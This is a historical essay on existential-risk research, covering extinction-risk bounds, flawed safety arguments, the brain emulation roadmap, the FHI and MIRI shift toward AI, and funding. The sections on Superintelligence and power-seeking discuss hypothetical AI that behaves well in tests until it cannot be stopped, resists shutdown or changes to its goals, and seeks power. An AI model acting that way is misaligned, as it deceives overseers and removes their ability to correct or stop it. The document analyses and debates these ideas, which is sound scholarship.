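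The two sides can agree on all of this arithmetic but disagree about whether people may count the fact that they are alive as evidence. Much of the philosophical disagreement over the doomsday argument is about the same question. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on an effective altruist forum, also concludes that simple estimates from past frequencies are probably all right, though its author acknowledges that many clever people disagree.

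### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Researchers linked to the institute later used the same kind of reasoning to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall started from the fact that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction is *r*, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − *r*)^200,000, which is very close to e^(−200,000*r*) when *r* is small.

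| Annual risk *r* | 200,000*r* | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 14.3 | About 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 87,000 | 2.3 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.23 | About 8 in 10 |

An annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 is nearly excluded, because humanity would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. At a risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so a risk of that size is unlikely but possible.

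The probability that the risk has a particular value depends on how plausible that value seemed beforehand, as well as on the figure in the last column. Someone who initially thought a risk of 1 in 87,000 was as likely as a risk close to zero should now give the 1 in 87,000 figure a probability of about 9 per cent. Someone who initially thought a risk of 1 in 14,000 was as likely as a risk close to zero should now give the 1 in 14,000 figure a probability of less than one in a million.

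A longer record lowers the upper limit on the annual risk of extinction. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and if its whole history counts, an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 would have given it a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors knew that survivorship could bias this result. A species needs time to develop language and science before it can date its fossils, so scientists will always look back on a fairly long past. To test how much this matters, they added a step to the model at which a species becomes able to study its own history. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits hardly change. Even when the step is expected to take billions of years, the limit for one-in-ten luck rises only from about 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, if extinction were common, most of the few species that reached science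 would have done so early and would see only a short history behind them.

The method fails if science always takes the same amount of time to develop. If that time were 195,000 years, every species that studied its past would have survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence. The researchers found a fixed time implausible because cultural change depends partly on chance. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

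They also compared their limits with evidence that does not depend on human survival. Fossils suggest that mammal species die out at a rate of 1.8 or fewer per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.7 million years. Both figures are compatible with the limits. Very large volcanic eruptions come closest to conflicting with them, because one estimate is that they occur every 17,000 years. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in southern Africa did well before and after it.

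The limits put the natural extinction risk at no more than 0.7 per cent a century, and probably below about 0.1 per cent. If Leslie's estimate of 30 per cent over five centuries was roughly right, almost all of the risk must come from people. This gave researchers a good reason to spend less time on asteroids and more on weapons and new technology, though it does not show that Leslie's estimate was right.

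Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that the case for this is much more speculative. For example, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, which is only an assumption, the risk that year was more than four times their higher limit for natural risk.

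The survival method is of little use for newer dangers. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and even with an annual extinction risk as high as 1 in 35, they would have had a one in ten chance of surviving that long. No machine far more intelligent than people has existed yet, so the number of years in the calculation is zero and the chance of having survived is 1 whatever the risk. Humanity's long history is therefore no evidence either way about the risk from superintelligence.

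### When the safety argument may be wrong

At the 2008 conference, Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, spoke about the chance that its new accelerator would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number is hard to trust because physicists make mistakes far more often than once in 10⁴⁰ arguments.

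Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A report that works out the probability of disaster really gives P(X|A), the probability if its own argument is sound. The probability people need is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The three researchers illustrated it with invented numbers:

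- The report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, so P(X|A) = 10⁻⁹.
- The argument looks very solid, with one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, so P(not A) = 10⁻³ and P(A) = 0.999.
- Even if the argument is flawed, disaster is unlikely, at one in a thousand, so P(X|not A) = 10⁻³.

The total is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. If the report's figure had been 10 per cent, the same correction would lower it to 9.99 per cent.

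One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is probably generous to the report. One analysis of medical papers suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and his colleagues divided the possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
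- **Model.** The designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons in a test in 1954 and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

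The bomb is the most worrying example, because experts in a mature science knew that the stakes were high and still got it wrong.

Ord and his colleagues then turned to particle accelerators. An influential analysis had put the risk of strange matter from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York at less than two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it estimated. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom showed that the argument had overlooked the selection effect.

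Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings had made a stronger case for the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, because a disaster would require all three of their arguments to fail. They argued that any tiny black holes the collider made should evaporate almost at once. Black holes that did not evaporate should carry an electric charge, and Earth would already have captured similar ones created by cosmic rays without being destroyed. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, those that could consume Earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

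Even so, Ord and his colleagues thought the case incomplete. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths in return for the collider's discoveries, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a disaster that the safety argument had missed, P(X|not A) × P(not A), would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw in the argument was as low as one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and nobody had shown that it was. They recommended further analysis by a group that included people from outside physics. CERN went ahead, and the collider has run for years without harm, as almost everyone expected. It would probably also have run without harm if the risk had been one in a million.

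Their weakest number is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They admitted that people have very little idea what it should be, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were only one in a million, the one-in-a-billion estimate would only double. Most mistakes in a safety argument do not make the feared event any more likely, just as an error in a proof does not make the theorem false.

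They had better answers to some other objections. One was that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk was lower than reported. They answered that a figure of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the risk to be lower. Another was that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since no argument for its safety is perfect. They replied that nobody knows of any way a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and people should trust the report, the estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

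The formula also applies well to claims that an AI system is extremely safe. A company that claimed one chance in a billion of catastrophe would have to show that its argument was far more reliable than most published science. This would be harder for the company than it was for CERN, because physicists have well-tested theories of particle collisions, while nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained AI system will do in new circumstances.

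For most published estimates of AI risk, however, the formula makes little difference, because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, people who warn about AI claim probabilities that are "very far from tiny". The formula also lowers extremely high estimates, as Ord and his colleagues noted, so it favours neither pessimists nor optimists. If an argument gives a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe but has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10 per cent if it were flawed, the overall probability is about 72 per cent.

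### A roadmap for copying a brain

Eric Drexler and Robin Hanson had both written about copying a human brain into a computer, but neither had worked out in detail what this would require. In May 2007 the institute invited neuroscientists and experts in scanning, computing and nanotechnology to Oxford to list the obstacles. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) presented the results in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technology roadmap that divides the goal into separate problems and estimates what it would take to solve each one. They published it as a technical report, a format that the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* describes as being for work too brief, technical or far from mainstream interests for a journal.

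Whole brain emulation means modelling a particular brain on a computer in enough detail that the model would behave as the original would. The roadmap has three main stages. First, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. Software then turns the images into a model of the cells and their connections. Finally, a computer runs the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

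How hard it is to emulate a brain depends on how much of the brain's detail must be reproduced. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. The table shows five of these levels, with the computing power each would need to emulate a human brain in real time and the year they expected a supercomputer to provide it if the trend continued.

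| What the model includes | Operations per second | Expected year |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| The firing of each neuron and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Voltages and electric currents within each cell | 10²² | 2033 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each cell | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

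Most of the experts at the workshop thought one of the middle three rows would be enough, but the fourth row needs ten million times as much computing as the second.

The approach assumes that finer detail stops mattering at some level. Forecasters can predict the weather without tracking each air molecule, and Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that something similar is true of brains. If it isn't, they would have had to start from the finest level of detail, at the bottom of the table. The philosopher Corry Shores examined the project's philosophical assumptions in *Misbehaving Machines* (2011). The experts at the workshop deliberately set aside questions about personal identity, so the roadmap does not settle whether the copy would be the same person.

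In 2014 Sandberg built a simulation that accounted for some of the uncertainty by choosing the unknowns at random. Each run picked a level of detail, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a rate of progress in computing, then calculated when emulation would become possible. The resulting spread of dates represents the uncertainty better than a single date would, but it still depends on what the modeller thinks is plausible.

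The roadmap's hardware forecast was close at first. A supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard ranking in 2022, three years later than expected. Progress has since fallen well behind the forecast. In late 2025 the fastest machine on that ranking was still below 2 × 10¹⁸, so reaching 10²² by 2033 would require a gain of more than 5,000 times in eight years, compared with less than 2,000 times in the previous seventeen.

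Brain scanning has advanced a great deal. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Another group used the map to build a simple model in which each neuron fires when its inputs are strong enough. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that real flies use in feeding. In 2025 a team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which contains roughly half a billion connections but is less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

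Turning a map into a working copy has proved harder. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons, but forty years later nobody has a computer model that reproduces everything the worm does. Microscope images show which cells connect, but not directly how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience.

The institute and the Foresight Institute held a follow-up workshop in Oxford in 2023, with many of the original participants. Sandberg judges that many of the "blue-sky visions" of 2007 had become practical by then. He is not a neutral judge, because he helped to organise the field and has hoped for its success for decades. The evidence from flies and mice supports him on scanning, but no one has emulated the whole brain of a mouse or a person.

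Roadmapping applies only partly to AI. Brains exist, so Sandberg and Bostrom could list what had to be measured and check progress on each stage separately. In 2008 nobody could make such a list for an AI designed from scratch, because nobody knew which design would work. The estimates of the brain's computing power were easier to reuse, and AI forecasters still use them as a rough yardstick. But the estimates did not show whether brain emulation or AI would come first, and computers could converse fluently before anyone had finished mapping a fly's brain.

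## 2009 to 2014: AI becomes the main concern

In 2009 Bostrom began a book of his own on existential risk, with a single chapter planned on AI, as in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Sandberg recalls that the chapter soon outgrew this plan, because the dangers of machines that improve themselves raised far more questions than anyone had expected. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a whole book on AI, and by then AI safety was one of the institute's main subjects.

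### How one chapter took over the book

The institute's work on human enhancement was winding down by 2010. According to Sandberg, its researchers had come to think enhancement would matter less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes, and the academic debate about it had settled into fixed positions. That year the mathematician Stuart Armstrong wrote a technical report for the institute on how to make an AI indifferent to a particular event, such as someone switching it off.

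The best evidence for the date of the change is the programme of the Winter Intelligence Conference, which the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford from 14 to 17 January 2011. Sandberg calls it the institute's first conference explicitly focused on AI, though one of the four days was about the unity of consciousness and another covered animal, emotional and group intelligence. On the third day, Bostrom spoke about how to control a superintelligence and Yudkowsky about why friendly AI is harder than it looks. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the company DeepMind, spoke about combining neuroscience with machine learning to build AGI. In an informal poll, participants' median estimate for when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, according to *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011).

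On the last day, a smaller group discussed about 125 pages of Bostrom's manuscript. The organisers described it in the programme as part of a book on "the intelligence explosion", so Bostrom had changed the subject of his book by January 2011.

The institute hired Armstrong and the computer scientist Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In January 2012, Sandberg forwarded an advertisement for a three-year fellowship on machine superintelligence to the Extropians' mailing list (*Oxford*, Sandberg 2012). The university offered between £29,099 and £39,107 a year for research on the long-term future of machine intelligence, not for building AI applications. In December 2012, the institute helped run a conference on the risks of AGI, which formed the second half of the main annual meeting for people trying to build it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook,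 gave the keynote at another Oxford conference in September 2013.

### The Singularity Institute turns to mathematics

The Singularity Institute also shifted from outreach to research in these years. Since 2006 it had spent most of its effort on outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In mid-2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation that ran courses on new technology, offered to buy the conference. The institute provisionally decided to cut back on outreach at that point, according to its *2013 in Review*. The sale closed in December, and the director told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". As part of the deal the institute agreed to give up its name, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

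In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) gave several reasons for concentrating on mathematics. Oxford and Cambridge had more prestige for outreach than MIRI did. Few people knew enough to do good work on how AI might develop and which policies would help, but mathematicians might take up a clearly stated problem whether or not they worried about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours.

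One of these problems concerns an AI that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Suppose it wants to build a successor that reasons by the same rules:

1. It has to be sure that whatever the successor proves is true. For every sentence φ, it must therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ".
2. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this statement for some φ can also prove φ itself.
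3. A system that proved the statement for every φ would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones.
4. A consistent AI can't fully trust a successor that reasons as it does. If it builds only successors with weaker rules, their reasoning gets weaker with each generation.

MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. A related difficulty is Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and two Google employees worked on this for a week in November 2012, at a workshop that MIRI (2013) counts as its first. They replaced truth with probability. If their system gives a sentence φ a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it also assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is in that range. The system can therefore describe its own probabilities to any degree of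 precision but never exactly, which is enough to avoid the paradox.

Both problems are about machines that reason by formal proof. The most capable AI systems of the following decade were neural networks trained on data, and their builders had little direct use for either result.

MIRI held five workshops in 2013 with 35 researchers, only three of whom were assistant professors or held a more senior university post. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the director judged that the institute had published about as much research on friendly AI that year as in all its earlier years combined. But he reported that the researchers he most wanted to work with often found the work too informal or unclear. At the end of the year MIRI had five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

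### Three new institutes

Seth Baum, who had reviewed *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011. They used the methods of professional risk analysts. In an early study, they modelled how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch nuclear weapons.

Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Price has recalled sharing a taxi in Copenhagen the year before with Tallinn, who told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. AI was prominent in the founders' early publicity. Reason's *I, For One, Welcome Our New Robot Overlords* quotes Price and Tallinn's warning against assuming that a greater intelligence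 would be like a human one, "just a lot cleverer".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, became CSER's first executive director. The centre drew press coverage in 2012, but according to its *About us* page, its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. They worked on biological and environmental risks as well as AI.

Max Tegmark, who had worked with Bostrom on the risk of doomsday, founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area in 2014 with Tallinn and three others. MIRI (2014) listed it among the groups that could take over public outreach on AI. None of the three new institutes limited itself to AI, but Tallinn co-founded two of them, and AI worried him most.

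### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book has fifteen chapters, but its central argument needs only a few steps:

1. People will probably build machines that are much more capable than themselves, most likely through AI.
2. The change from roughly human ability to far greater ability could be quick, and the first project to get there might become more powerful than everyone else.
3. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so great intelligence does not guarantee goals that people would like.
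4. Many different goals make power useful, because an agent with more resources can usually achieve more of what it wants.
5. A machine that understood this would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety.
6. The makers would therefore have to get the machine's goals right before it became powerful, and they might have only one chance.

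Bostrom used a simple equation to describe the speed of the change. The rate at which intelligence increases equals the effort put into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Once a machine does most of its own design work, the effort grows with its intelligence, and the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that effort is proportional to intelligence and the first doubling takes a year.

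| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 6 months | 3 months |
| Stays the same | 1 year | 1 year |
| Quadruples | 4 years | 16 years |

The top row shows the runaway growth Yudkowsky imagined in 1996, and the bottom row shows progress that soon becomes very slow. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Bostrom thought a rise lasting between minutes and a few years was more likely than one lasting decades.

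The claim about goals, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is easier to defend because it is only about what is possible. His best-known example is a machine whose sole aim is to make paperclips. It could be excellent at engineering without considering whether paperclips are worth making. It would also have reason to take over mines and factories, and to prevent people from switching it off or changing its aim, since either would mean fewer paperclips.

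Bostrom considered two kinds of remedy. People could limit what a machine can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet, or shape its goals. He thought limits would only work for a while, and that goals were hard to state safely. A machine with the goal of making people smile, for instance, might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

### Objections to speed, agents and politics

Robin Hanson had argued in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that no single project was likely to race ahead of the rest of the world, because innovations come from many places and spread. Bostrom replied that a lead of a few months could be decisive if progress were fast enough. AI has so far advanced through many models from several competing companies, which fits Hanson's view better. Gradual change gives people more chances to correct mistakes, though competition may discourage them from pausing to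 do so.

Eric Drexler, who had joined the Oxford institute in 2011, doubted that anyone needed to build a single machine with goals of its own. In a 2019 report he described an economy of separate AI services, each doing a limited task and then stopping. One might design a bridge, for instance, and another check the design. Such services would avoid some of the risk, but customers also want AI that can finish long tasks without supervision, and companies have built such agents.

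Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objected that Bostrom and others had treated a political problem as a technical one. Pueyo, an ecologist, imagined a world in which programmers had solved alignment but governments left the economy to the market. The earnings that firms keep are then

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where F is output, wL is wages, iK is what the owners of capital receive, δK is wear and tear, and g is taxes. Firms that keep more can grow faster, so competition would favour firms that pay less to workers, governments and eventually even their owners. Humanity could lose out although every machine did what its firm wanted.

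Bostrom had already described a similar gradual loss in 2002, which he called a whimper. The scenario also depends on governments and owners doing nothing while their income disappears. But Pueyo is still right that a machine's obedience to its designers would not be enough.

### Would machines seek power?

The step about power has received the most detailed criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

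- **Usefulness.** Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- **Pursuit.** Many intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic pursuit.** Many are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The philosopher Thorstad accepts that power is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could also have several goals, and some of them might restrain it.

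Defenders of Bostrom's argument reply that training can give machines the wrong goals, as researchers have seen on a small scale. An agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these are simple systems making small mistakes, and that a machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned too, but harmless. He also thinks language models understand instructions too well to make the crudest errors. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds.

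That exchange is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still do something else when it can act. But Thorstad is right that language models weaken one part of the 2014 case. Bostrom's most vivid examples involve a machine that follows a short, badly worded goal literally, and today's models learn a great deal about what people mean.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the claim about power a mathematical basis. In a simplified version of their result, an agent can either shut down or keep running and then choose one of three other final states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent does better by keeping running in the other 18. This majority grows as the agent has more options to choose from if it keeps running. Turner and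 his colleagues conjectured that the best strategies would tend to involve gathering resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad raises three difficulties:

- Avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to keep its options open could want this in order to save whales.
- Engineers could replace the single shutdown state with a large set of harmless ones that the agent can't leave, such as counting different sheep. With nine of these against the three other states, the best reward would fall among the harmless ones three-quarters of the time. Most agents would then choose to count sheep. If a clever agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states tells us little about what it will do.
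- Training does not hand out rewards at random. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and this is no accident, however many other crimes he could have committed.

Defenders still have a good reply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad sets out, requires only that some misaligned systems, not most, seek power in ways that matter, and one very powerful system might be enough. People may also be a poor guide to how AI would behave, because Thorstad's scruples come from human nature and a human upbringing, while an AI's would come from a training process whose results nobody can fully inspect.

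Thorstad shows that the usefulness of power is not enough to imply catastrophe. Anyone predicting catastrophe must also give a reason to think that training will leave at least one powerful system with far too little concern for people. Neither Bostrom in 2014 nor Turner and his colleagues gave one that applies to machines trained on human writing, but Thorstad has not shown that such training reliably prevents this outcome.

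### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Even someone who accepted Bostrom's argument could think that other dangers deserved more effort. Around 2013 and 2014, effective altruists developed a test for comparing problems. It asks how much good solving a problem would do (importance), how few resources it already receives (neglectedness), and how far extra effort would get (tractability). The Oxford mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt later wrote the three as factors:

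good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

If one problem receives $1 million a year and another receives $1 billion, an extra $100,000 increases funding for the first by 10 per cent and for the second by 0.01 per cent. If the two are equally important and tractable, and each doubling of effort is about equally likely to solve a problem, the money does about a thousand times as much good on the neglected one. The assumption about doubling is a reasonable guess when nobody knows whether a solution will take a million dollars or a billion.

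The table roughly summarizes how researchers around the Oxford institute and MIRI tended to see four technologies and problems in the early 2010s.

| | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Could cause extinction, or help to prevent other disasters | Only a handful of full-time researchers | Uncertain, though MIRI had begun to state problems precisely |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Could cause extinction through new weapons | Very few researchers | Low, with no assemblers to study |
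| Biotechnology | Engineered pandemics could kill billions | Governments spent billions on health and biodefence, but little of it on the worst cases | Fairly high, through vaccines, monitoring and laboratory rules |
| Climate change | Very harmful, but unlikely to cause extinction | Thousands of researchers and hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Known measures, but strong political resistance |

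AI scored well mainly because it combined very high stakes with very few researchers. Yudkowsky pointed to this neglect when he explained MIRI's mission in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). In his view, "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own".

Nanotechnology and AI seemed similarly important. In the informal survey at the 2008 conference, the median participant gave nanotechnological weapons and superintelligent AI the same 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. AI became the higher priority because more people were trying to build it, and because a superintelligence might invent molecular assemblers anyway.

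Biotechnology deserved more attention than it received. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which was a more concrete warning than anyone had about AI. But researchers worried that publicly describing the worst biological attacks might help someone carry one out.

The test can't correct a bad guess about any of the factors. A problem may also be neglected because nobody can do much about it. Someone who cared mainly about people alive at the time and thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon could sensibly have put climate change or ordinary pandemics first.

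### What caused the turn

The test came too late to have started the shift to AI, because Bostrom's manuscript was already about AI by January 2011. At most, it helped researchers justify the change and persuade others, although Sandberg says the institute had discussed from early on where extra work would do the most good.

Progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, also came too late to explain the shift to AI, though Ough links the change at Oxford to advances in AI in the early 2010s. The breakthrough usually credited with convincing the field came in autumn 2012, when a University of Toronto network competed in a major contest to label pictures. The right label was missing from its five guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. By then the Oxford institute had held its conference and employed both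 of its AI safety researchers, and MIRI had provisionally decided to cut its outreach. MIRI did not mention neural networks when it explained its strategy for 2013. The results probably helped *Superintelligence* find readers, including the technology founders who later put money into AI safety.

The first large donations for AI safety arrived in 2015, so they can't explain the shift to AI either. Smaller sums made the shift easier. The Oxford Martin School gave Bostrom's group £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, but the grant was for research on future technology in general and would also have paid for work on nanotechnology. From 2013 to 2016, the insurer Amlin paid the institute to study an unrelated subject. The end of the enhancement project may have mattered more than any new grant, because the staff no longer had to work on a subject they had taken up partly for the funding.

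Personal networks explain who took part. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had known one another through the Extropians' mailing list since the 1990s. MIRI held its November 2013 workshop at the Oxford institute, and Tallinn helped found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute. But these friendships can't explain why the group chose AI over nanotechnology. The same people had been equally interested in both, and the Oxford institute hired nanotechnology's most famous advocate in the year it turned to AI.

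The remaining explanation for the shift to AI is the arguments themselves, which fit the dates best. Bostrom directed the institute, and he found more to say about AI than about any other danger. But I. J. Good had published the core idea in the 1960s, and Yudkowsky had reached most of the rest by 2003, so the arguments alone don't explain why the shift came around 2010. By then Bostrom had a small staff, a finished enhancement project and a book to write, which may help explain the timing.

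## 2005 to 2022: Who paid for the research

Large donations for AI safety came too late to explain why Bostrom's group turned to AI around 2010, but they affected how fast the subject grew afterwards and which parts grew most. Until 2015, most of the Oxford institute's funding was not given for work on AI. By 2022, the field depended heavily on money from a few people who had made fortunes in technology.

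### The Oxford accounts

Sandberg gives the main sums that the Future of Humanity Institute received. The table sets them beside what each funder wanted or allowed.

| Source | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford, 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Broad long-term questions, with some thought for how governments might use the answers |
| The same school, 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change and its effects on society |
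| The insurer Amlin, 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Whether insurers endanger the whole industry by sharing the same flawed models |
| Private donors, before 2016 | £0.76 million | No conditions listed |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $1.8 million | AI projects that the researchers had proposed |
| European Research Council, mid-2010s | €2 million | Better rules than the precautionary principle for decisions under extreme uncertainty |
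| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | £13.3 million | Research and training largely of the institute's choosing |

The first four rows add up to about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of the institute's funding up to 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. These shares add up to 100 per cent without the European Union's enhancement project or the Future of Life Institute's grants, so the breakdown can't be complete.

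The Martin School's funding terms were broad enough to cover AI, and Bostrom wrote most of *Superintelligence* while the school was the institute's main funder. Amlin, whose terms were much narrower, paid for a scoring system for systemic risk in insurance.

The two Open Philanthropy grants totalled more than three times the first four rows combined. Open Philanthropy cared a great deal about AI, but its funding broadened the institute's work. The institute set up a biosafety team, a two-year programme for young researchers, and scholarships for doctoral students in subjects as varied as law and zoology. It grew to about 40 staff at its peak.

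By then AI could also attract conventional academic funding. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research in many subjects, promised £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre opened in Cambridge in 2016, with partners in Oxford, London and Berkeley. It studied both the present and the long-term effects of AI.

### Wealthy individuals

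The Singularity Institute had no university backing and relied on individual donors. After Brian and Sabine Atkins, the most important was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who gave about $1.6 million over the years. In 2009, the institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget for that year.

Its staff later discussed their failings in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. Yudkowsky admitted that he had been unable to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. It survived until it found a capable director, Luke Muehlhauser, only because donors kept giving. A funder that demanded results each year would probably have stopped paying. Muehlhauser recalled that when he telephoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody from the institute had asked them for advice before.

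Jaan Tallinn was another major donor to the institute, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He later helped found the centre at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, so his money reached several organisations that outsiders might have thought were independent of each other.

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, shortly after it brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly with Musk's money. Researchers at Bostrom's institute received about a quarter of it. Many of the other applicants were established academics who had not worked on AI safety before, so the competition showed that funding could draw new people into the field.

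### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

The field's largest funder began as one of its best-informed critics. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with good evidence that they helped people. In GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

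In an interview recorded in GiveWell (2011), the institute's staff described a plan to convene experts who would make sense of research on popular subjects such as diet. The plan had little obvious connection with superintelligence. Tallinn told Karnofsky that he would like to see "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut a machine down if it behaves abnormally. In their exchange in GiveWell (2011), Tallinn also conceded that nobody knew when anyone would need such tools, and Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his problem with the work.

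Karnofsky (2012) then published a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He had three main objections:

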